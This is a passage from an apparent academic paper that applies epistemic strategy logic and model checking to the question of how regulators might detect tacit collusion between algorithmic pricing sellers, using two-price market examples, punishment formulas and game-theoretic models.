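| (Earlier "uninformed" semantics) | Yes | No |

The first three rows are as expected. A player who knows only her opponent's strategy cannot predict the outcome, because she does not know what she will do herself, but she can work it out once she has laid down her own coin.

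The last row shows the inconsistency that Belardinelli and colleagues found in earlier logics. Those logics vary the history but keep the actual joint strategy fixed, so they treat an agent as ignorant of the others' strategies when it reasons about the past but fully informed of them when it reasons about the future. As a result, Player 1 can know in advance that the coins will match but no longer know it once they have matched, even though it has forgotten nothing.

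This would invalidate a test for collusion. "Seller 1 knows that seller 2 would answer an undercut with a Low price" is a statement about the future. When prices are public, the earlier semantics makes it true whenever seller 2 would respond this way, even if seller 1 is unaware of it.

Knowing a strategy also changes what an agent can do. If player 2 knows player 1's strategy, she ought to be able to make the coins match. The usual uniformity condition prevents this because it requires her to act the same way whether player 1's coin, which she cannot see, shows heads or tails. Belardinelli and colleagues require her to act the same way only in histories that fit the strategies she knows. Only one of the two histories fits player 1's strategy, so she can copy a coin she cannot see. Similarly, a seller could match a secret discount if it knew its rival's rule for giving discounts.

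But it could not respond to a discount that broke the rule. If a rival departs from a strategy the seller knows, the seller can consider no history possible, and by the definition it then "knows" every statement, true or false. In Sierra Miranda and Studer's logic, which builds on this one, what an agent knows is therefore guaranteed to be true only if the agents whose strategies it knows have followed them. An auditor who overrides one seller's price to see how the other reacts violates this condition. To model the experiment, we would have to treat the override as an event in the environment or leave the other seller in some doubt about the first seller's strategy.

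### Knowing that the other knows

The sets A_a are a fixed part of the model, so every agent knows them. If seller 1 knows seller 2's strategy, seller 2 automatically knows that seller 1 knows it. Sierra Miranda and Studer drop this assumption by replacing the sets with an "information perspective", which is a set of sequences of agents. The sequence ab means that a knows b's strategy, abc means that a knows that b knows c's strategy, and aba means that a knows that b knows a's strategy. A truthful perspective that contains a sequence such as abc must also contain bc, since a cannot know that b knows something unless b does know it. For a's strategy to be common knowledge between a and b, the perspective must contain ba, aba, baba and so on without end.

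They illustrate why depth matters with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The players must put down cards in order, starting with a 1, and can give one another only limited hints. In a simplified position, player a moves first, then b, then c. Player a sees that b has a 1 and c has a 2. She could tell b about the 1, but telling c about the 2 is better. If b realises that a would do this only because b has a 1, then b plays the 1 and c plays the 2, so one hint leads to two cards being played.

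Player a's strategy is to give c the hint if b has a 1, and otherwise to tell b that she has none. If the perspective contains ba, b knows this strategy, so when she sees the hint to c she knows that she has a 1. Without ba, b has to allow for a strategy that gives c the hint whether or not she has a 1, so she learns nothing about her own card. With ba alone, b would understand the hint, but a would not know that. To give the hint safely, a has to know that b will understand it, which requires aba.

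A second example requires common knowledge. Agents a and b have the numbers 0 and 1, have told each other so, and must agree on one of them, a problem computer scientists call binary consensus. Sierra Miranda and Studer count a number as agreed only if it is common knowledge. Agent a's strategy is to pick the smaller number, but it could have been to pick the larger, and b does not see the choice. They prove that a's choice is common knowledge if and only if a's strategy is. If b does not know a's strategy, b thinks a may have picked 1. If b knows the strategy but a does not know that b knows it, b knows the choice, but a thinks b may not. In the same way, a gap at any later level of knowledge about the strategy makes some statement of the form "a knows that b knows that a knows …" about the choice false, and common knowledge requires all of them to be true.

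Oddly, negative introspection can fail in this logic, meaning that an agent can be ignorant of something without knowing that it is ignorant. Suppose b does not know a's strategy, and therefore does not know what a will do next. The definition lets b consider situations in which agents know more than they actually do, including some in which b knows a's strategy. So b does not know that it is ignorant. Negative introspection holds when all strategies are common knowledge, and it always holds in Huang and van der Meyden's logic. The two logics can therefore differ on whether a competing seller knows that it is ignorant of its rival's strategy.

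### The depth that tacit collusion would need

When two patient sellers both use grim, each has a reason to stay High if it knows that the other uses grim. The sequence 12, in which seller 1 knows seller 2's strategy, is therefore enough for seller 1, and 21 is enough for seller 2. Because a strategy covers every situation, each seller can predict its rival without knowing what the rival knows. This agrees with Aumann and Brandenburger's result, which does not require the players' knowledge of one another's strategies to be common. Even 12 and 21 can be more than necessary, because knowing that the rival has some punishing strategy is enough to deter a seller from cutting its price. The Q-learning sellers of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept prices high without relying on either kind of knowledge.

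Knowing its rival's strategy can also be enough for seller 1 to start collusion. Suppose both sellers are charging Low. If seller 1 raises its price, it earns 0 instead of 1 for one period. If its rival uses copy-the-rival, both will charge High from the next period on. Raising the price is then at least as good as staying Low if 3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/3.

But suppose seller 1 knows only that seller 2 will go High once seller 2 knows that seller 1 intends to stay High. Seller 1's price rise then resembles the hint in Hanabi. It works only if seller 2 knows enough about seller 1's strategy to interpret it, and seller 1 can rely on it only if seller 1 knows that seller 2 has this knowledge, which is the sequence 121. So a seller may need less knowledge to maintain a high price than to propose one.

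The consensus theorem does not settle whether collusion requires common knowledge. It counts only common knowledge as agreement, and it assumes that b never sees what a has chosen. Sellers with public prices see each other's choices every period, and their profits depend on the prices they charge, whether or not they have agreed on those prices in this sense.

### Why common knowledge needs a different formula

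If we did want to test for common knowledge, we would need a formula for it. The operator for ordinary common knowledge is C_G, and C_G φ is true at a point if φ is true at every point we can reach by a chain of steps that each keep the local state of some member of G unchanged. We can bring strategies into D_G by adding their names to G, but Huang and van der Meyden show that this does not work for C_G. A larger G means more knowledge under D_G, because D_G keeps all the components in G fixed together. Under C_G, each step has to keep only one of them fixed, so a larger G allows more steps and means less knowledge.

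Suppose that both sellers use grim, that Σ contains the sixteen pairs from before, and that the market is at its start. Let φ be the statement that seller 2 is about to charge High. Then D_{1,σ(2)} φ is true but C_{1,2,σ(2)} φ is false, because one step can keep seller 1's observation fixed while changing seller 2's strategy to always Low. The next step can keep that strategy fixed and change everything else. Two steps can lead anywhere in the model, so C_{1,2,σ(2)} φ is true only if φ is true everywhere.

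Their repair leaves the strategies out of the group and puts them in a condition:

∃x.C_H(e_{σ(G)}(x) ⇒ φ).

The formula means that, for some joint strategy of group G, it is common knowledge in group H that φ holds if G uses that strategy. The chains can now pass through points where G uses other strategies, because φ has to be true only where G uses the strategy in x.

This is still a hypothetical statement. If x is a state in which seller 2 uses grim, both sellers commonly know that, if seller 2 uses grim, it will answer an undercut with a Low price. They know this even if seller 2 in fact always charges High. To state that seller 2's actual strategy is common knowledge, we can adapt the earlier formula for knowing a strategy:

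∃x (e_{σ(2)}(x) ∧ C_{1,2} e_{σ(2)}(x)).

With sixteen pairs and public prices, seller 2's strategy is not common knowledge at the start. It becomes common knowledge after HL, because HL shows that seller 2 uses always Low and both sellers see HL. A single period of public prices can therefore take the sellers from no knowledge of seller 2's strategy to common knowledge of it.

The repair checks the strategies only at the end of a chain. Huang and van der Meyden point out that this does not capture what agents would commonly know if the joint strategy were common knowledge from the start. Capturing that would require every step in the chain to keep the joint strategy fixed. They sketch a more general operator that would do this, but leave its study to future work. The difference disappears if all the sellers see the same things, because any chain then reduces to a single step.

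### What an algorithm can decide

Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a formula is true of a given finite model. A problem is in PSPACE if the memory it requires grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, and in EXPSPACE if the memory grows at most exponentially. A "complete" problem is as hard as any in its class. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

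| Logic | What agents remember | Restriction | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and van der Meyden, full logic | Current observation only | None | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Same, simpler statements about time | Current observation only | Each statement about time must say "in every future" or "in some future" | PSPACE-complete |
| Same, without ∃x and e_i(x) | Current observation only | σ(i) may still appear in D_G and C_G | PSPACE-complete |
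| Same, perfect recall | Everything observed | None | Undecidable |
| Belardinelli and colleagues | Everything observed | Hierarchical information | Undecidable |
| Belardinelli and colleagues | Everything observed | All actions public | Decidable |
| Sierra Miranda and Studer | Everything observed | No common-knowledge operator | Decidable |
| Sierra Miranda and Studer | Everything observed | Common-knowledge operator allowed | Open |

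The formulas for a knowledge test fall into the easier part of Huang and van der Meyden's logic. "Seller 1 knows seller 2's strategy" uses ∃x but doesn't refer to time, and a formula about next period's price needs only the simpler ways of expressing time. The PSPACE results assume that a computer can decide within PSPACE whether a given joint strategy belongs to Σ. Even then, an algorithm that uses only polynomial memory may take exponential time.

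Information is hierarchical if we can rank the agents so that each sees at least as much as the one below. Maubert and Murano prove that model checking under the uninformed semantics is decidable when information is hierarchical, as long as formulas respect the ranking and knowledge statements do not refer to strategies introduced outside them. The informed and uninformed semantics differ most clearly in distributed synthesis, the task of finding strategies with which several agents meet a common specification. If the specification mentions knowledge and information is hierarchical, the task is decidable when the agents do not know one another's strategies and undecidable when they do.

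Depth of knowledge is less of an obstacle. Sierra Miranda and Studer show that a formula with k nested knowledge operators depends only on sequences of at most k + 2 agents, so a computer can ignore longer ones. Common knowledge has no such bound. Formulas in their language can also describe only a fixed number of steps ahead, since "next" is the only temporal operator.

### Posted prices and secret discounts

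In a market, posted prices are public actions and secret discounts are not. Public actions help because, in the models of Belardinelli and colleagues, each state and joint action lead to exactly one next state, so the starting point and the sequence of actions determine the whole history. If everyone sees the actions, agents can be uncertain only about the starting point. Sellers may have secrets, such as their costs, if these were fixed at the start. Demand that shifts at random would have to be modeled as the moves of another player, which everyone would also have to see.

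Information is hierarchical if, for example, a platform that sells in its own marketplace sees every discount that independent sellers offer, while they see only its posted price. If the sellers have perfect recall and know one another's strategies, no algorithm can check every formula for every market of this kind, though some particular markets may still be easy to check. If each seller instead uses only its latest observation, Huang and van der Meyden's results apply and the problem is decidable, with or without secret discounts.

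The result for public actions also requires that sellers never change their strategies. Belardinelli and colleagues exclude such changes partly because it is unclear whether an informed agent should then know only the others' current strategies or every strategy they have used so far. For sellers that learn, the first would mean having a copy of the rival's current price table, and the second would mean having its whole training record.

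### Fifteen prices

A decidable problem can still be far too large for a computer to solve in practice. Take two sellers with 15 possible prices each, whose strategies depend only on last period's prices. Ignoring the first period, there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. A deterministic strategy picks one of 15 prices in each state, so each seller has 15²²⁵ strategies, or about 10²⁶⁴, compared with 32 in the two-price market. The difficulty is the number of strategies, since a single strategy is only a table with 225 entries.

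No program can go through so many strategies one by one. Symbolic model checkers avoid this by representing whole sets of states and strategies as logical formulas. In 2014, Huang and van der Meyden built one for a fragment that has σ(i) but not ∃x, and found it much faster than tools that list every strategy. It can handle D_{1,σ(2)} but not, as written, the formula for knowing a rival's strategy. MCMAS-SLK, another symbolic checker from that year, also assumes agents without memory. According to Huang and van der Meyden, its language does not seem able to express what an agent knows when it takes its own strategy into account. They also say that its models do not allow the same actions to have different results, which rules out random demand.

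The alternative is a smaller Σ, such as a collection of pricing rules taken from trained programs. With 1,000 rules for each seller, there are a million pairs and at most 225 million global states, which a computer can list. We can then eliminate ∃x by naming each global state and writing out the cases, as Huang and van der Meyden do in their proof for the full logic. But a smaller Σ also gives the sellers knowledge, as HL did in the two-price market. If only one of the 1,000 rules ever responds to a certain price with a certain cut, a seller that sees that response knows its rival's entire strategy.

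## What the knowledge test says about competing and colluding sellers

The two-price market shows how much a test for collusion depends on the choice of Σ. No published study seems to have applied epistemic strategy logic to collusion between pricing agents, so the truth values below are a new derivation from Huang and van der Meyden's definitions. As before, each seller earns 3 if both charge High and 1 if both charge Low. If only one charges Low, it earns 5 and the other earns 0.

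### Who knows the rival's strategy

Taken literally, the knowledge test is the formula for "seller 1 knows seller 2's strategy":

∃x (e_{σ(2)}(x) ∧ K_1 e_{σ(2)}(x)).

The formula should be true of two grim sellers and false of two always-Low sellers. Let Σ contain the sixteen pairs from before. Two grim sellers charge High in every period, so seller 1 can never rule out that its rival always charges High, and the formula stays false. Perfect memory would not help, because all the remaining candidates would have produced the same history.

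For two always-Low sellers, whether the formula is true depends on how much they remember. A seller that sees only last period's prices cannot tell an always-Low rival from a grim one that it undercut earlier, so the formula is false here too. A seller that remembers the first period can identify its rival's strategy, because always Low is the only one of the four strategies that opens with a Low price. The formula is then true from the end of the first period. With full memory, the literal test therefore classifies the competing sellers as colluding and the colluding sellers as competing.

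| What Σ contains and what sellers remember | Two grim sellers | Two always-Low sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pair in use | True | True |
| Sixteen pairs, last prices only | False | False |
| Sixteen pairs, full memory | False | True after the first period |
| All 32 strategies for each seller, full memory | False | False |

In the last row, a strategy has five entries, one for each state, and seller 1 learns only two of them when prices stay steady. The other three are unknown, so 2³ = 8 strategies fit what seller 1 has seen, whether the prices were all High or all Low.

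In the first row, the sellers know each other's strategies whatever those strategies are. A regulator who modelled the grim sellers with sixteen pairs and the always-Low sellers with one would clear the grim sellers, who are colluding, and convict the always-Low sellers, who are competing. Even if the regulator used the same Σ for all sellers, the result would depend on the choice of Σ.

Replacing K_1 with D_{1,σ(2)} makes the test worse. The formula then concerns what seller 1 would know if told seller 2's strategy, which trivially includes that strategy, so the formula is true of any two sellers.

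### Two equilibria

Perhaps the test should look at whether the sellers' strategies are good replies to each other. Huang and van der Meyden's best-response formula is for games that players play once, but we can apply it to the repeated market by treating the choice of a strategy as a single move. The payoff is then the average profit per period, which is 1 − δ times the discounted total. With δ = 0.6, seller 1 earns the following:

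| Seller 1's strategy | Against always High | Against always Low | Against grim | Against copy-the-rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always High | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Always Low | 5 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Grim | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy-the-rival | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |

The first period has a weight of 0.4 in the average, and all later periods together have a weight of 0.6. Undercutting a grim rival therefore yields 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, which is less than 3.

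The best-response formula is true of both sellers when both use grim, because 3 is the highest figure in the grim column. It is also true when both use always Low, because no strategy earns more than 1 against always Low. It is false of two always-High sellers, because either could earn 5 by switching strategies. So the formula can be used to rule out sellers who charge High without good reason, but not to distinguish collusion from competition.

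Whether the formula holds also depends on Σ. Two copying sellers satisfy it if Σ contains only the four strategies. If Σ contains all 32, seller 1 can do better by alternating between Low and High, so that it undercuts in one period and its rival undercuts in the next. It then earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, an average of 5/(1 + δ), or 3.125. This makes the formula false, although the sellers' behavior hasn't changed.

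Aumann and Brandenburger give an example of players whose knowledge of each other's choices leads them to the worse of two equilibria. Rowena and Colin each choose one of two actions. They earn 2 each if both choose the first action, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. In one situation, each is certain that the other will choose the second action, so each rationally chooses it, and they earn 1 each. Rowena does not even know that Colin knows what she will do.

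More knowledge would not guarantee the better equilibrium. When three or more players have only probabilistic conjectures about one another, Aumann and Brandenburger's result requires those conjectures to be common knowledge. Even then, it implies only that the conjectures form some equilibrium.

Huang and van der Meyden also express perfect cooperative equilibrium, a solution concept that game theorists introduced to explain cooperation that Nash equilibrium cannot. It requires each player to do at least as well as it could if the other player always gave a best response. In a single period of the two-price market, the best response is always Low, so the most a seller could earn against such a rival is 1. Both charging High gives each seller 3, and both charging Low gives each 1, so both outcomes meet the requirement. The concept excludes only the two outcomes in which one seller undercuts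 the other and leaves it with 0. It can explain why sellers might charge High even in a single meeting, but it also allows competition.

### One rule with several outcomes

The same ambiguity appears if we give the sellers knowledge-based programs, which specify what an agent does depending on what it knows. Suppose each seller is programmed to charge High if it knows that its rival is about to charge High, and to charge Low otherwise.

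A computer cannot run this program directly, because what the sellers know depends on what they do, which in turn depends on what they know. Huang and van der Meyden therefore look for implementations. An implementation is an ordinary joint strategy that prescribes the same actions as the program when the agents' knowledge is worked out on the assumption that they are using that strategy. In effect, Σ contains only that joint strategy, so the strategy is common knowledge.

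If both sellers always charge High, each knows that the other will charge High, and the program requires it to do the same. The same reasoning applies if both always charge Low, so both cases are implementations of the program. The sellers have the same instructions and complete knowledge of each other's strategies in both cases, but they earn 3 in the first and 1 in the second. There are four more price paths, because the program requires only that the sellers charge the same price as each other in every period. They could start High and then stay Low, start Low and then stay High, or alternate from either starting price.

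An implementation also has to match the program only in states that actually occur. If both sellers always charge High, nobody undercuts, so the program doesn't restrict what would happen if somebody did. Two grim sellers implement it just as well as two always-High sellers. Someone who found this rule in the sellers' software therefore wouldn't know what price they would settle on or whether they would punish a cut.

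Some programs have no implementation. Suppose seller 1 keeps the rule above, but seller 2 charges Low if it knows that seller 1 is about to charge High, and otherwise charges High. Seller 1's rule requires it to match seller 2's price, while seller 2's rule requires it to charge a different price from seller 1, so every pair of prices breaks one of the rules.

### Can sellers know each other's strategies and still choose independently?

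The best-response formula keeps the rival's strategy fixed while it varies the seller's own. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, argues that this is inconsistent with the players knowing each other's strategies, because a player that knows what strategy the other is choosing can adapt its own choice to it, and then the two choices are no longer independent. He is criticising a 1987 model by Robert Aumann, in which rational play leads to a correlated equilibrium, a generalisation of Nash equilibrium that allows the players' actions to depend on related signals.

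He calls a player "cognizant" if its conjecture about the other's strategy would be right whichever strategy the other chose. This is more demanding than being right about the strategy the other does choose. In his example, the two suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma are in a room with their lawyer, who will announce their testimonies in court. Each serves one year if both deny the crime and four years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves five. Each hears what the other proposes to say and can still change their own testimony. If one switches to confessing, the other will too, so neither can betray the other. Both therefore deny, without needing a binding agreement.

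Aumann and Brandenburger only require players to know what the others actually choose, so Frahm's argument does not refute them. His argument also has less force in a repeated market than it might seem, because a fixed strategy can already respond to what a rival does. For example, a grim seller's price depends on its rival's price, but its strategy stays the same. We could model the lawyer's office similarly, as a longer game in which the suspects make proposals and have fixed strategies for revising them.

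But the best-response formula assumes that changing one seller's program would leave the other's unchanged. If seller 2 can read seller 1's program and rewrite its own before any customers arrive, the profit of 5 from undercutting an always-High rival may never be available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) treats possible correlations of this kind, between a player's own choice and its information about others' choices, as an open question raised by the usual approach. With software, the answer depends partly on who can read and change the programs, and how often.

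### Programs that rivals can read

*Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo, 2016) models two firms that set prices through algorithms that respond to past prices. Customers arrive at random times, and each firm can replace its algorithm only at random times. In between, the firm is committed to its current algorithm, and its rival can learn what that algorithm is.

A two-day example shows why this favours high prices. Each firm earns 2 a day if both charge High and 1 if both charge Low. If one firm undercuts the other, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. Firm 1 uses a version of copy-the-rival that starts Low. Firm 2 knows this and can choose its algorithm on day 1. With probability μ, Firm 1 can replace its algorithm on day 2.

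- If firm 2 charges Low on day 1, it earns 1 that day. On day 2 it earns 1 if firm 1 has not changed its algorithm, and at most 3 if it has. The total is at most 1 + (1 − μ) + 3μ = 2 + 2μ.
- If firm 2 charges High on day 1, it earns nothing that day, but firm 1 will copy the High price on day 2 unless it has changed its algorithm. Firm 2 can then undercut and earn 3. The total is at least 3(1 − μ) + μ = 3 − 2μ.

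High is better on day 1 if μ is below 1/4. Firm 1's commitment to copy gives its rival a reason to raise its price. In every equilibrium of the example, the firms together earn more than the 4 they would earn by competing on both days.

Salcedo's general result is much stronger. If customers arrive often enough and revisions are rare enough, the firms' joint profits are almost certain to be close to the monopoly level in every equilibrium once both have had a chance to revise. A firm that finds its rival committed to a grim algorithm does best to go along with it, because the rival's algorithm is likely to stay in place for a long time. In this model, knowing the rival's strategy does lead to collusion, and always Low against always Low does not last.

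Salcedo's result depends heavily on revisions being rare. Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, study a related model in which β is the weight a seller gives to what happens after its rival's next revision. Salcedo's result applies as β approaches zero. At an interest rate of 5% a year, even a β of 0.5 would mean firms revise their algorithms once every 20 years on average, while five revisions a year would put β at about 0.99.

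When β is low in Lamba and Zhuk's two-price model, a seller responds to a rival that always charges High by always charging Low. It responds to a rival that always charges Low by copying. Copying doesn't reduce its profit for now, since both will charge Low anyway, but it gives the rival a reason to start copying at its next revision. Once both copy, both charge High. In their simulations, both sellers charging High is the only equilibrium outcome at β = 0.4. At β = 0.85, many outcomes are possible, including one in which both sellers always charge Low.

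Lamba and Zhuk still expect readable algorithms to encourage collusion, because some of the lower-profit equilibria require sellers to hold very specific beliefs about long, irregular sequences of algorithms. They prove that if each seller's choice may depend only on the rival's current algorithm, at least one seller eventually earns roughly the monopoly profit or more. That restriction seems reasonable, but it limits how sellers use their knowledge. Without it, two sellers who can read each other's programs perfectly might compete or collude.

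### Knowing only that rivals will match

Colluding sellers may also know far less than this about each other. Harrington (2017), in *A theory of collusion with partial mutual understanding*, asks what happens if firms know only that their rivals will at least match a price rise. His firms sell similar products, observe one another's past prices and start at the competitive price. It is common knowledge that they are rational, that they will at least match any price rise up to a ceiling, and that if any firm fails to do so, all will return to the competitive price for good. Nobody knows who will raise the price, when, or by how much. Harrington suggests that firms might reach such an understanding by publicly announcing that they will not undercut their rivals.

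He proves that prices will never fall and will eventually settle at a common level, but one lower than grim strategies could sustain. Prices stop lower because the first firm to raise its price loses customers until the others follow, and the gain from another rise shrinks as the price approaches the monopoly level.

A numerical example (not Harrington's own) shows the size of the effect. Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells 10 − 2p + q units when it charges p and its rival charges q. The competitive price is 10/3, or about 3.33, and joint profit is highest at 5. With δ = 0.6, two firms that knew they were both using grim could sustain a price of 5. If they know only that price rises will be matched, a firm will lead a rise from a common price p only as long as the future gain exceeds the immediate loss. This is true up to

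p = 10/(3 − δ) ≈ 4.17,

which is halfway between the competitive price and 5.

Harrington rules out the possibility that a firm would go further because it expected its rival to lead the next rise. The argument works down from the ceiling. No firm would raise its price to the ceiling, because the others would only match it. Since every firm knows this, a rise to the step just below the ceiling would also only be matched, so no firm would lead that rise either. The same reasoning applies to each lower step until it reaches the price at which leading a matched rise is worthwhile.

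If each of two firms is convinced that the other will raise its price first, both will wait, and the price will stay at the competitive level. Harrington needs further assumptions about initial beliefs to show that the firms will eventually learn to coordinate on a higher price.

The literal knowledge test fails for firms that succeed in raising prices. They do not know each other's strategies, so the formula is false of them. We could replace it with a formula for what they do know, which is that rivals will match a price rise. But that formula would also be true of firms that wait for each other and never raise their prices.

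### A formula for punishment

The logic can express properties of sellers' strategies, such as that rivals will match a price rise, without referring to what the sellers know. In the two-price market, the relevant property is that a seller charges High as long as its rival does, but switches to Low after the rival undercuts it.

Let HH be the statement that both sellers have just charged High, and LH the statement that seller 1 has just charged Low and seller 2 High. Let High₂ and Low₂ mean that seller 2 has just charged that price, and let ◯ mean "in the next period". Then seller 2 has a punishing strategy if the following formula is true:

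P₂ = D_{σ(2)} [(HH ⇒ ◯High₂) ∧ (LH ⇒ ◯Low₂)] ∧ ¬D_{σ(2)}¬HH ∧ ¬D_{σ(2)}¬LH.

D_{σ(2)} fixes only seller 2's strategy, so the part in square brackets covers what seller 2 would do if seller 1 stayed High and if seller 1 undercut, even if only one of these ever happens. The last two parts require that HH and LH both occur somewhere in the model when seller 2 uses this strategy. Without them, always charging Low would count as a punishing strategy, because a seller that never charges High can never break either condition.

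With the sixteen pairs in Σ, the four strategies give these results:

| Seller 2's strategy | Next price after HH | Next price after LH | P₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always High | High | High | False |
| Always Low | HH never occurs | LH never occurs | False |
| Grim | High | Low | True |
| Copy-the-rival | High | Low | True |

This formula is the first to distinguish two grim sellers from both two always-Low sellers and two always-High sellers. The best-response formula could not distinguish two grim sellers from two always-Low sellers, and two always-High sellers charge the same prices as the grim pair.

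P₂ is also much less sensitive to Σ. Once Σ contains a way for seller 1 to keep matching a High price and a way to undercut one, adding more strategies cannot change the result for a given strategy of seller 2. If Σ contains all 32 strategies for each seller, seven of seller 2's count as punishing, including the version of copy-the-rival that starts Low, as in Salcedo's example. But if Σ contains only the pair in which both sellers use grim, LH never occurs and P₂ is false. P₂ doesn't use ∃x either, so it belongs to the part of the logic where model checking is in PSPACE.

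K_1 P₂ means that seller 1 knows its rival would punish an undercut. If seller 1 may use any of the four strategies but seller 2 may use only grim or copy-the-rival, K_1 P₂ is true once both have charged High. If all sixteen strategy pairs are possible, K_1 P₂ is false because, for all seller 1 knows, seller 2 might always charge High. In that case, a collusion test that required K_1 P₂ would not flag two grim sellers, but a test that required only P₁ (the same formula with the sellers exchanged) and P₂ would. It seems better to drop the knowledge operator from the test and look directly at the strategies.

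P₁ and P₂ establish that the sellers would respond to a price cut, but not that the response would be enough to deter one. To ensure deterrence, we can also require that the two strategies be best responses to each other. Two grim sellers with δ = 0.6 meet this requirement. Two copying sellers with the same δ do not if Σ contains the alternating strategy, but they would if δ were at least 2/3. The requirement would also exclude nearly all of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learning pairs.

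### Price matching

Suppose that a shop starts with a High price, promises to match its rival's price, and updates its own every night. It made the promise to reassure its customers, with no intention of discouraging its rival from cutting prices. In the two-price market this strategy is copy-the-rival, so P₂ is true. The shop has the same strategy and the same observations as a seller that copies in order to punish, so every formula in the logic, not just P₂, has the same truth value for both.

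Such price matching may not be harmless. The rival gains as little from undercutting the shop as from undercutting a seller that meant to punish it. Lamba and Zhuk conjecture that simple copying algorithms are particularly good at enabling collusion. Regulation aimed only at collusion may also miss part of the problem. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that algorithmic pricing can raise prices in competitive markets, and that a single firm with a superior algorithm can be enough to cause this. Treating the shop like a punisher is therefore probably a mistake if the aim is to identify collusion, but it may not be if the aim is to protect buyers.

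The problem gets worse when there are more than two prices. In the numerical example above, a firm that cares only about this period's profit and expects its rival to charge q does best to charge (10 + q)/4. If the rival's price falls by 1, the firm will cut its own by 0.25. The firm is optimising independently, but it would satisfy a formula that required only some price cut after an undercut. This difficulty does not appear in the two-price market because a short-sighted seller there charges Low whatever its rival does. In a more realistic market, the formula would have to specify a response larger than the short-sighted one, and specifying it requires knowing costs and demand.

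Profits matter even when sellers choose between only two prices. P₂ refers only to prices, so a grim seller in the market with loyal customers satisfies it even though High is the competitive price there. We can exclude this case by adding the condition that undercutting would raise profit for one period.

P₂ can also be false of sellers that sustain high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that algorithms can learn reward and punishment schemes that do not depend on the rival's actions. Prices stay high because an algorithm punishes itself after it deviates. P₂ would not identify such a scheme, since it is about how seller 2 responds to seller 1.

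### Origins, probabilities and margins

How the sellers came to have their strategies doesn't affect which formulas are true. Two managers might have agreed on grim, a programmer might have written it for both sellers, or two learning programs might have arrived at it separately. Harrington (2018) considers the last possibility, in which managers independently adopt learning algorithms that come to use collusive pricing rules. In the model, σ(1) and σ(2) are grim in all three cases, so the same formulas are true. The sellers' intentions make no difference either, unless they affect what the sellers would do in some situation.

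Probabilities, which the logic also lacks, can decide whether a seller has a reason to charge High. Suppose both sellers have charged High so far, and seller 1 thinks that its rival uses grim with probability q and otherwise always charges High. With δ = 0.6, undercutting from now on earns an average of 2.6 against grim and 5 against always High, so its expected value is

2.6q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2.4q.

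Staying High earns 3, which is at least as good as cutting the price if q is 5/6 or more. A seller that is 99% sure of facing grim should keep its price high, and one that is 50% sure should cut it. In the logic, K_1 P₂ is false for both sellers.

The best-response formula also shows only which profit is larger, not by how much. It is true both at δ = 0.6, where undercutting a grim rival costs a seller 0.4 per period on average, and at δ = 0.51, where undercutting costs only 0.04 and a small error in estimating demand could make it look profitable. The formulas do not depend on how far apart High and Low are either. If the profits stay in the same order and the sellers are patient enough, two grim sellers that hold their price one cent above the competitive level satisfy the same formulas as two that charge twice the competitive level.

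## When an outside observer could establish the difference

A formula such as P₂ is true or false of two sellers whether or not anyone outside the market can tell. A regulator has to find out whether it is true, usually with less information than the sellers have. We can represent the regulator as an observer, o, who sets no prices but sees some of what happens. Whether o knows that the sellers are colluding depends on whether any explanation other than collusion fits everything o has seen.

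### One price record, two explanations

Suppose that the sellers' costs are either low or high and do not change. At low cost, profits are the same as before. At high cost, they are as follows:

| | Seller 2 charges High | Seller 2 charges Low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges High | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Seller 1 charges Low | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

High is now the best response to either price, because it earns 2 rather than 1 against High and 1 rather than 0 against Low. An independent optimiser therefore charges High when costs are high and Low when they are low, a strategy we will call follow-the-cost.

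Both sellers see the cost and all prices, while o sees only the prices but remembers them. Each seller uses grim, follow-the-cost or always Low. This gives nine pairs of strategies and, with two levels of cost, eighteen runs. Let Col be the statement that the sellers are colluding, meaning that costs are low and P₁ and P₂ are both true. (The condition on costs excludes cases where High is the competitive price, as it was in the market with loyal customers.)

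| Costs | Both sellers use | Prices o sees | Col |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Grim | Always High | True |
| Low | Follow-the-cost | Always Low | False |
| High | Grim | Always High | False |
| High | Follow-the-cost | Always High | False |

If we include mixed pairs, both sellers charge High in every period in five of the eighteen runs. They are colluding in only one of these. In the other four, costs are high and each seller uses either grim or follow-the-cost. So if o sees only High prices, K_o Col and K_o ¬Col are both false, however long o watches. A Low price in the first period would let o rule out collusion, because two grim sellers never start Low, but no sequence of prices in this market would let o establish it.

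By the definition of knowledge, o can always tell whether the sellers are colluding if and only if Col has the same truth value in any two histories that look alike to o. If even one history without collusion fits the record, o does not know that the sellers are colluding, however unlikely that history is. But o may still know other things about their strategies. For example, seeing High prices lets o rule out always Low, which nondeducibility on strategies would not allow.

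The same problem arises with more than two prices. In the earlier numerical example, each firm sells 10 − 2p + q units when it charges p and its rival charges q. If each unit costs c to make, the competitive price is (10 + 2c)/3 and the price that maximises joint profit is (10 + c)/2. If both firms charge 5, they may have no costs and be sharing the monopoly profit, or they may have a cost of 2.5 per unit and be competing.

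### How long to wait

An observer may not need to recognise collusion immediately. A weaker requirement is that whenever the sellers collude, o eventually knows that they have done so:

□(Col ⇒ ◇K_o ◆Col).

Here □ means "at all times from now on", ◇ means "now or at some later time", and ◆ means "now or at some earlier time".

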